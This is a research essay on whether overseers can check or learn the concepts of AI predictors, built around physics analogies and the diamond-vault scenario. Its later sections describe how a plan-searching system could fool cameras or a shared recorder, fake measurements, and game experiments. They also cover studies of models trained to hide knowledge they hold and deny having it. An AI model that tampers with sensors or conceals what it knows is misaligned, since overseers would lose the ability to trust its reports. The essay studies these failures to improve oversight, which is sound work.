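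Jha and colleagues conjecture a strong version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same type of data converge closely enough that a translator between them can be learned without paired examples. Their results support this for text encoders, all of which learned from human writing. A network that predicts camera images has a different objective and different data from a text encoder, so the conjecture does not cover translating its activations into human language.

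Ontology mismatch would cause another problem, because vec2vec cannot indicate that something has no translation. It produces an output for every input, and its training rewards outputs that look like ordinary embeddings in the target space. If a predictor had a concept that people lack, a translator trained this way would tend to present it as a familiar one.

With the spring, a translation can pass all these tests and still be wrong. If many springs start at random points in their cycles, their positions and velocities form a round cloud when plotted against each other. A quarter turn swaps the two quantities, apart from a sign, but preserves the cloud's shape and all the distances within it. The translated states therefore look realistic, and translating a state there and back recovers the original. The swap also preserves the form of the law, so checking predictions of later states wouldn't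 reveal the mistake. But one moving spring whose position and velocity the experimenter already knew would be enough to correct it.

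## Can an overseer check a model's physics without translating it?

An overseer who can't translate a model's concepts may still check what the model produces. In physics, the overseer can compare the model's predictions with new observations, test its proposed designs in a trusted simulator, or have a computer check its formal proofs. These checks don't require looking inside the model, but people must first state in their own terms what they are checking.

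| Check | What people must state | What they can leave unexplained | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions against observations | Which readings to compare, and how close they must be | How the model makes its predictions | Situations like those tested |
| A design in a simulator | The laws, the goal and the limits on parts | Why the design works | The physics in the simulator |
| A formal proof | The theorem, its definitions and its axioms | How the argument works | Every case the theorem describes |

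Comparing predictions requires the least understanding from people. Researchers could see that the transformers trained on orbits made accurate forecasts even while disagreeing about whether the networks contained Newton's law.

### Detectors that work in simulation

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space and time, produced, for example, when two black holes merge. The LIGO observatories detect them by sending laser light along two 4-kilometre arms and combining the light that returns. People designed these detectors, but *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better ones.

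The search starts from a template, a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as a laser's power or the distance between two mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so changing the numbers can turn one layout into another. A program called Urania ran about a thousand optimisations in parallel, keeping the best designs and deleting parts that made no difference. Urania is not a neural network and has no learned ontology, but anyone asked to approve its designs still has to judge layouts that no person devised.

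People supplied everything needed for the check. An existing simulator, Finesse, calculated each design's noise and response to a gravitational wave. The researchers chose four frequency ranges of interest to astronomers and limited the parts to realistic values, such as a 200-kilogram maximum for suspended mirrors. For each range, they set a baseline by optimising more than 50 parameters of Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors.

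More than 50 of Urania's designs beat this baseline in simulation. The largest gain in sensitivity was between 2.2 and 5.3 times, depending on the frequency range. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could therefore detect these events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large (4.1³).

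Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. One of them, meant for detecting supernovae, contains two 10-gram mirrors. To find out what these mirrors did, the researchers set all the mirrors' masses to infinity in the simulator, so that light could no longer push them. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, which showed that the design uses the pressure of light as an amplifier. Another design was so hard to understand that they accepted a simpler version with half the sensitivity. They published the other designs after only automatic simplification, hoping other physicists would learn from them.

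The simulator also gave good scores to some bad designs. It calculates sensitivity at a list of separate frequencies, and when the list was too short, Urania produced detectors with very narrow resonances at those frequencies. Using 100 frequencies solved this. The search also left out thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. Some of the simplified designs had far too much of it, so Krenn and colleagues optimised them again with a minimum light path of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. They could correct both mistakes because they already knew about resonances and thermal noise. They would not have caught a design that exploited an effect no physicist knew was missing from the simulator.

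These designs are also easier to inspect than a neural network, whose activations have no labels. An engineer who doesn't know why a detector works can still read the blueprint and see which parts are mirrors and which are lasers.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program called the kernel can check every step. In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that obeys these equations and starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

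People chose the statement to prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had published four versions of it. A and B assert that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and C and D that it can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of C that also established D. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

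The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, keeps the fluid from being compressed. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that for every positive ν there is a smooth force that starts the fluid from rest and makes its top speed grow without limit as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays bounded. The theorem takes a few lines and the whole paper about 165 pages.

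A reader who can't follow the argument can still see why the theorem requires f to be smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and define f as whatever the left-hand side comes to, which makes the equation hold automatically. The hard part is finding a flow for which the infinite terms cancel and leave a smooth f. If the formal statement had omitted this condition, Lean would have accepted a far easier proof, but the theorem would have been far less interesting.

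By November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove that a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks this and two other new results by how well people had digested them. The proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, is readable. The Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, is enormous and exists only in Lean. Mathematicians can use that theorem before anyone can explain why it is true. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written after OpenAI's announcement, describes Lean as a new kind of time stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing an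 explanation.

### Checking the right statement

Lean's *Comparator* checks a proof submitted by one person against a theorem that someone else has written in a separate file. According to its documentation, a pass means that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel check. This assumes that the kernel has no relevant bugs and that the definitions in the theorem file are trustworthy.

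The guarantee weakens if the solver may fill in part of the statement. Suppose the challenge is to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a second statement, which the solver should fill in as "true" or "false". The solver can instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of such solutions, possibly by a person.

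People can also write the wrong theorem by accident. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a continuous function f on a set K that is closed and bounded. A standard theorem says that f has a maximum if K is not empty:

There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

Swapping the first two parts gives a different statement:

For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

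This is trivially true because x can be y. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and someone who trusted the theorem's name might think the proof was about maxima.

When a statement is impossible to prove, the failed attempts give at least some warning. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which an AI agent repeatedly failed to prove three statements and suggested increasingly drastic changes to the proofs. The statements were false, but several rounds of the AI's own checks had missed this, and a person discovered it by constructing counterexamples. The swapped statement about maxima would give no such warning, since its proof would succeed immediately.

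AI can do some of this reviewing. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 197 cases from real Lean projects, asking whether the formal version matched the original mathematics. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. That is accurate enough to be useful, but not for an overseer to rely on it alone. This is also an easy kind of translation, because people can read both versions.

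Lean can't check whether a theorem's equations describe the world, either. A real fluid is made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so OpenAI's theorem shows a limit of the equations rather than a new behaviour of water. To prove that a plan keeps the diamond in the vault, someone would have to define "diamond" formally and supply an accurate theory of the building. If the only accurate theory were the predictor's, the overseer would still have to translate it.

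### A correct forecast of a misleading camera

An overseer can check predictions directly, but only against what the sensors record. If a plan leaves a perfect picture of the diamond in front of the vault's camera, a model that predicts the picture will be right about every frame even though the diamond is gone.

More generally, let s be everything that happens in the vault, and g(s) the complete series of camera readings that results. A test of the predictor compares its forecast with g(s). If two courses of events s₁ and s₂ have

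g(s₁) = g(s₂)

then the same forecast passes in both, and no amount of accuracy tells the owner which one occurred.

Some hidden facts show up in later readings, as the spring's energy does once its camera is no longer stuck, but others never do. For example, a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 moves exactly like a mass of 2 on a spring of stiffness 2, because the motion depends only on the ratio of stiffness to mass. A predictor could therefore forecast every position perfectly without representing the mass.

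The vault's predictor is different because, as Christiano and colleagues argue, it has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video. But the owner still can't detect the tampering from the forecast. Comparing the forecast with the real video wouldn't help in time either, because the owner has to decide whether to carry out the plan before that video exists.

### When do more sensors help?

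An extra sensor helps if it detects something the existing ones miss. A weighing scale, for example, would distinguish the two masses. In the vault, more cameras could help a great deal if no single trick fools them all.

Suppose that one plan in 100,000 protects the diamond, and one plan in 100 fools any given camera, independently of the other cameras. With one camera, there are about 1,000 deceptive plans for every plan that works. The ratio falls to 10 with two cameras and to 0.1 with three. But if one plan in 10,000 tampers with a recorder that all the cameras share, there will be at least 10 deceptive plans for every plan that works, however many cameras the owner installs. Because the system searches for plans that look good, even a rare trick of this kind can account for most of the plans it finds.

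The owner could keep some sensors out of the predictor's training and show their readings only to the people who label the videos. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that a reporter trained on those labels might learn to predict the hidden sensors' readings and simulate a person who had seen them. This objection applies only when the readings are used in training. If the owner uses a hidden sensor only to inspect the vault afterwards, it will still expose any tampering that doesn't affect the sensor itself.

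Another proposal is to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then ask it about sensors that nobody has installed. The training data come only from sensors that existed, so the model's answers about imaginary ones may be strange. A worse problem is that the security system might have found and tampered with the imaginary sensor if it had been real, and an accurate model would then predict the false reading.

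### When do experiments help?

Acting on a system can reveal facts that watching it does not. If both masses are at rest and an experimenter pushes each with a force of 2, the lighter one initially accelerates at 2 and the heavier one at 1. The two can be told apart on camera only after the push. The experimenter needs to know how hard the push was and be able to trust the camera's record of what followed.

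In the vault, the sensors that record an experiment or the machines that carry it out might have been tampered with as part of a plan. An experiment designed by an AI could also create the evidence of tampering that it was supposed to uncover. The owner might respond by treating a room as suspicious only if a short experiment can make it look suspicious, assuming that it takes less time to reveal tampering that has already happened than to fake the evidence.

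The Alignment Research Center shows how this could fail with an example in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would then take 10 steps, and exposing 3,100 would take 300. Faking a problem in an untouched room might take only 200 steps, so the room with 3,100 steps of tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

The center says these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. People could avoid some of them by using only experiments they fully understand, such as pushing the mass. But simple experiments may not expose tampering by a system much more capable than the people testing it.

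## Can people or overseer models learn a concept they do not yet have?

Fu and colleagues already knew Lagrange's formula when they matched a network's 172 terms to it. Their match doesn't show whether they could have learned the law from the network if nobody had ever written it down, which is what matters to an overseer whose model uses concepts people lack.

To study this question, an experimenter needs a learner who lacks the concept and an independent way to mark the learner's answers. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests showing the learner new examples, asking for the concept's value in each, and comparing the answers with the values the machine computes. The learner should take the same kind of test before the lesson, so that the experimenter can tell learning from prior knowledge. A second group that practises without a teacher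 would show how much of any improvement comes from practice alone.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that grandmasters lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

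AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations and that it gives AlphaZero a reason to prefer one continuation to another. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of different strength disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it had considered. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into a worse one. They looked for a v such that

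v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

and kept the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible, so that v would involve few neurons. (A working version also has to rule out v = 0, which meets the condition trivially.) For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to name the concept or label any positions. Other positions where the same inequalities held served as examples of it, which the researchers called prototypes.

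This procedure produces many useless directions, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the prototypes, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

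The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing it is indirect evidence of novelty, since an idea can be rare in human games even though some grandmasters know it.

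The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
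|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This improvement is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general. The two filters also discarded more than 98% of the candidate concepts, so the result shows that some machine concepts are teachable but gives little evidence about the rest.

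### When a concept conflicts with good practice

Many of the concepts went against principles that chess players learn early. One combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's calculations included trading the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid, to gain a lasting positional advantage. In another, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn near its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

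The lesson failed for another concept, which involved preferring space and active pieces to material. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected its pawn advance because Black could try to keep an extra pawn.

In their written comments on the final puzzles, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies. So an overseer could learn a concept and still decide against using it. In chess this is usually a mistake, because AlphaZero's results show that it plays better than people. The vault's owner has no such record to rely on and might be right to overrule a plan that looks wrong.

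The players also learned the concepts without being given definitions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them, and it describes one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A player who has learned such a concept can use it to choose moves but may be unable to explain it to anyone else.

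*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment on a simpler task, with the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Its 1,155 paid participants collected points by moving through small networks of linked nodes. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points, but people tend to avoid losses. A learning program found the strategy after training on 1,000 networks.

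The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, in which later players could watch and copy a player from the generation before. In 15 of the populations, three of the first eight players were programs. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy unaided. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every generation after the first. About 30–50% of the people in later generations of the mixed populations also described it in writing.

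This is good evidence that people can learn a strategy they would almost never find themselves. But the strategy fits in one sentence, and people could see the average score of each player they might copy. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a program to copy. The vault's owner has no similarly reliable score to go by, because the camera can be fooled.

### Teaching a model a new word

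If a concept has no name, one option is to invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar names encourage researchers to see human concepts in machines. When a neuron is called the "sentiment neuron", people tend to assume that it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it tracks. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a long description in ordinary words, but think such a description would be too cumbersome to combine with other ideas. They also expect people to learn only concepts just beyond their present understanding, which is a reason to start with chess grandmasters.

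Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new word and trained only its numbers, leaving everything else in the model fixed. Each training example was a question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, then a reply that showed the concept, such as a reply of one sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant. To test its description, they used a "plug-in evaluation", in which they put the description in place of the word and checked whether the replies changed in the same way. The score is the share of the gap closed:

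(result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

One of Gemma's first descriptions gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. The synonym shortened Gemma's replies, although it had looked like a failure. When the researchers asked for a "lack answer", the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

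They also asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini turn the answers into a longer description. These are some of the scores:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
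| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The result for "like" is the most worrying for an overseer, because the model used the concept very well but the description missed most of it. With long answers, the new word itself captured only about a third of the effect.

A high score doesn't mean that a person would understand the description, either. Anyone who took "lack" in its ordinary sense would be misled. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, which poorly describes a wrong answer. The plug-in evaluation tests a description on a model. To find out whether the description helps people, researchers would have to give it to them and see whether they could classify new examples.

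The seven concepts were also familiar ones that the researchers had chosen. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", which describes a reply that a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when prompted with the trained word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. This shows that a word can elicit replies that fit a concept people would struggle to define, but doesn't show that the model can explain the concept. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about this work, Hewitt acknowledges that the researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

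### Worlds with invented laws

It is hard to be sure that a learner has never met a particular concept in chess or language, but an experimenter can be more confident about a law of physics they invented. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 simulated worlds, most of them with unusual laws. In one, the force between particles switches between attraction and repulsion over time. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

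A language model has up to 16 rounds to work out each law. In most worlds, it chooses where to release test particles, how fast they move and when to measure them. The simulator returns their paths with noise added. The model can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

Wiemann and colleagues mark the two separately. They run the program on particles that the model has never seen and divide its squared error by the variation in the true paths. Another language model compares the explanation with a scoring guide written by physicists. To pass, a model needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. They tested eleven models in this way. These three did best:

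| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 0.33 | 0.1 | 5% | 9% |

Newer models would probably do better, but these models' failures are informative. In one world, the particles belonged to three hidden species with strengths of +1, +3 and −2. In all ten of their runs, the two best models assumed that every particle had the same strength. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found evidence of different strengths and dismissed it as overfitting. In the world with invisible particles, neither model proposed that they existed. In one run, the model measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 invented a trap around the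 centre or prescribed fixed orbits. The models had enough data to suspect a missing object, but they kept adjusting laws that included only the objects they could see.

The choice of experiments also mattered. In the world where the force reverses, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered the reversal in one run by tracking particles for a long time. In another run, it measured only short intervals, over which the force hardly changed, and confidently reported a constant law.

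### When prediction and explanation part

How well a model predicts is not a reliable sign of whether it has found the right law. In a world with an inverse-square force between charges, GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly in four of five runs, but in those four it failed to predict the motion of a particle heading straight for the source, where the force becomes infinite. In one submitted program, the particle ended up hundreds of units away.

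The opposite case in Wiemann and colleagues' examples is less clear than it looks. Qwen3.5 predicted motion in the "fractional" world almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.0005, but its explanation scored only 0.5. It had reported an inverse-square force. According to the judge, this missed the main feature of the world, which the designers had defined with a fractional Laplacian. This is an equation for the field around a source that contains an adjustable power α. In two dimensions, the force it produces varies with distance r as

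force ∝ r^(2α − 3)

If α is 1, the force falls off as 1/r, as ordinary gravity would in two dimensions. If α is ½, it falls off as 1/r², with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Qwen3.5's fitted constant was 0.17, so the designers very probably used α = ½, and the judge marked down a correct law because it was written in an equivalent form. To test whether a learner has a concept, experimenters should ask the learner for the concept's consequences in new situations instead of comparing its wording with a reference answer.

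### Passing on what one model has learned

An overseer can also be a model, and a language model can at least learn about an invented law from written notes. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) had one model run experiments while another condensed the results into short lessons and common mistakes. They then gave the notes to the first model, without retraining it, and tested it on new runs. The notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score from 0.58 to 0.92 in one DiscoverPhysics world and from 0.52 to 0.85 in another.

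Condensing the notes mattered only in the first world, where giving the model records of past attempts didn't help. In the second, where the force reverses, the records alone raised the score to 0.82. Such notes are a promising way to teach an overseer model, but these came from experiments, not from the activations of a network with an unfamiliar ontology, and they contained ideas that a language model could already put into words.

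Real overseers also won't know that there is a new concept to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) put twelve language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. The researchers had secretly altered one law of physics in 14 of the 15 scenes and left the other scene unchanged. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in altered scenes, and the other eleven models made none.

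In one scene, a red ball started moving by itself while GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue one. The model postponed its planned test to investigate and found that pushing or throwing any object paused a hidden force on the red ball. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing it more turns didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40.

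False discoveries were common too. In the unaltered scene, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports because they claimed a new law or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. GPT-6 Astra's reports were almost always well supported but usually incomplete. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of altered runs, but none of its reports had enough evidence. An overseer would have no good way to tell which of Claude's reports were correct.

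### An overseer who lacks the concept

None of these studies is a complete rehearsal, but researchers could combine them into one. They could train a network from scratch to predict motion in an invented world, then ask overseers who don't know the law to learn it from the network. In the world with invisible particles, for example, the overseers might have to say which way a test particle would be pulled at a new location. The experimenter would compare three groups:

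- The first would receive only the recorded paths.
- The second would receive the same paths and the trained network, along with tools for reading its activations and finding examples of each feature.
- The third would receive the paths and a network with random weights.

If the second group did better than the others, they would have learned something from the trained network. The third group's results would show how often people or models see a meaningful concept in a network that has learned nothing. Another useful control would be to use a world with no invisible particles and count how many overseers report them anyway.

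Physicists already know the idea of invisible matter, so a test of human overseers would need a simulated world with a less familiar concept. For example, each particle could carry a hidden number q that changes by a complicated rule whenever two particles pass close to each other, and determines whether they attract or repel the next time they meet. Nobody has a word or an intuition for q, but the simulator can calculate it for any history, so the experimenter can mark the overseers' answers without understanding q any better than they do.

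Like the grandmasters, the overseers could study examples, in this case ones where a direction in the network's activations takes high or low values. Or researchers could train a new word for q in a language model and ask the model to explain it. Either way, the test would be to predict from new histories whether two particles will attract or repel. As with the spring, the test should include some histories that the network gets wrong, to identify overseers who worked out the physics themselves instead of learning the network's concept.

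Wiemann and colleagues admit that their worlds are unusual but not truly novel, because people designed them. A computer could instead generate rules for q at random, starting with short ones and making them longer. At some length, the overseers would stop learning q from the network even though the network still predicted well. Researchers could measure how much a new teaching method changes that length.

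## Where does the analogy between physics and oversight fail?

A method for reading models could pass every test on springs, orbits and invented worlds and still fail in the vault. How likely this is depends on what the physics tests leave out. Some of the missing features can be added to the tests, and researchers have already tried several of them, mostly on language models.

### The experimenter knows the answer

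In most experiments on trained networks, the researchers already knew the law they were looking for. They could hide it from the people interpreting the network, or invent a law that nobody could have learned from a textbook. But Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that somebody still has to know the answer. If even experts couldn't answer the test questions, there would be nothing to measure progress against.

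Hidden answers can also influence an experiment through the choice of method. Suppose researchers try 20 ways of fitting a probe, score them all against the hidden answers and publish the best. They didn't fit any of the probes to those answers, but they needed the answers to choose which one to publish.

Even careful studies use the hidden answers to make some of their choices. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tuned their techniques without them but used those answers to decide which techniques to feature in the main text. Mallen and colleagues have a rule for choosing which layer of a network to probe. An overseer could apply it without the hidden answers, but the researchers proposed it after seeing which layers gave the best results.

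Physics offers an easy remedy, because new systems take very little work to simulate. Researchers could develop a reporter on springs, freeze every detail of the method, and then test it once on a system they had never used.

### Predictors that contain people

The spring's predictor contains no model of a human. The camera copier stands in for the human simulator, but it only has to repeat one number. A large language model has learned to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so a reporter built from it has a much richer model of humans to imitate.

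Mallen and colleagues built this competition into language models on purpose. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 78 as the sum of 23 and 45 and rejects 68.

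The researchers then fitted linear probes using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe fitted to Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one fitted to correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap.

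The correct answer was therefore readable even when the model gave the wrong one. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's upcoming output, as a human simulator would. Testing on Alice's questions could not distinguish these behaviors, because the true answer and the model's output are the same there.

This success may not carry over to the vault. Training had rewarded the models for answering Alice's hard questions correctly, which nobody could do for the vault because its hard cases have no reliable labels. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, and a single word in the prompt triggers them. Some methods were fragile. One looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. In a test on one model, varying the wording of the questions reduced the share of the gap the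 method recovered from 67% to about zero.

Roger and colleagues studied measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure. One of their four datasets represents the vault with short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions. Three checks test the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether a printed description of them includes the word "Diamond". The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while altered functions fake the other two results.

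The researchers trained a model to predict the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector to tell real diamonds from faked ones. They had reliable labels only for simple programs with no faking. The detector could easily learn to report whether the checks would pass, because the model had to represent this to make its predictions.

In one technique, the researchers trained a probe to recognise cases where the checks disagreed, such as when two find the diamond and one doesn't, because something odd has probably happened in those cases. They then used the probe on cases where all three checks passed. The technique worked best on a dataset of stories about an AI that must make a profit and sometimes fools the auditor instead, but even there it performed far worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. On the vault programs, four techniques beat simple baselines, though Roger and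 colleagues call the remaining gap large in one place and small in another. On a dataset of faulty code that passes its tests, the simple baselines beat the new techniques.

In later work, the models hide what they know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trains models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One model writes replies suited to a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to get the secret was to write the beginning of a revealing reply and let the model finish it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal such knowledge.

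Neither approach would work on a network that outputs only positions. But researchers could borrow the idea of Bob for a physics experiment. They could train one network to predict both a spring's motion and the written answers of an observer who makes systematic mistakes, then test which of the two a reporter learns to read.

### Concepts without short definitions

The law of a spring fits on one line, and so does the formula for its position in any of the encodings considered so far. But "the person is safe" has no short definition in terms of positions and velocities. A search for short formulas could therefore succeed on every spring and still be useless for the questions an overseer cares about most.

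In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields and has no separate variables for people. Anyone giving it an instruction would have to express it in terms of fields. One reader replied that such an AI could simulate a wise philosopher and report the philosopher's opinion.

Another reader described how this could go wrong. Suppose training rewards the AI for predicting the philosopher's judgements. The AI might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, which would work perfectly during training. After the philosopher leaves, the AI can still predict the sound waves there, but they have nothing to do with philosophy. In the AI's terms, "the air pressure at this spot" may be far simpler to specify than "what the philosopher thinks".

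The best reply is that a concept's definition needs to be short only in the model's own terms. Results from the quirky models support this. No short formula determines whether a review is positive or whether one sentence implies another, yet Mallen and colleagues' best method recovered 92% and 86% of the gap on these questions. On five kinds of arithmetic, it recovered between 49% and 88%. But it recovered only 40% on science questions, so a concept's definition is not all that matters.

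The language models had an advantage here that a network trained on camera readings would lack, because people constantly write about what they like and dislike. A harder physics test could therefore use a question with no short formula for the answer, such as whether a damaged bridge made of several hundred beams will still be standing in an hour. The simulator can still determine the answer by simulating the next hour.

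### Concepts that split or disappear

Rewriting a spring's law in new variables loses nothing, because the old variables can always be calculated from the new ones. A new theory may have no counterpart for an old concept, or several. In Newton's mechanics, an object's mass is the force on it divided by its acceleration. In Einstein's special relativity, this ratio depends on the direction of the force:

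force along the direction of motion: force/acceleration = γ³m

force at right angles to the motion: force/acceleration = γm

Here m is the object's mass at rest and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so the two ratios are about 1.95m and 1.25m. Someone who asks for the object's mass in Newton's sense could get either ratio, or m itself. All three are practically equal at everyday speeds, so labels collected at those speeds can't determine which one a reporter will give.

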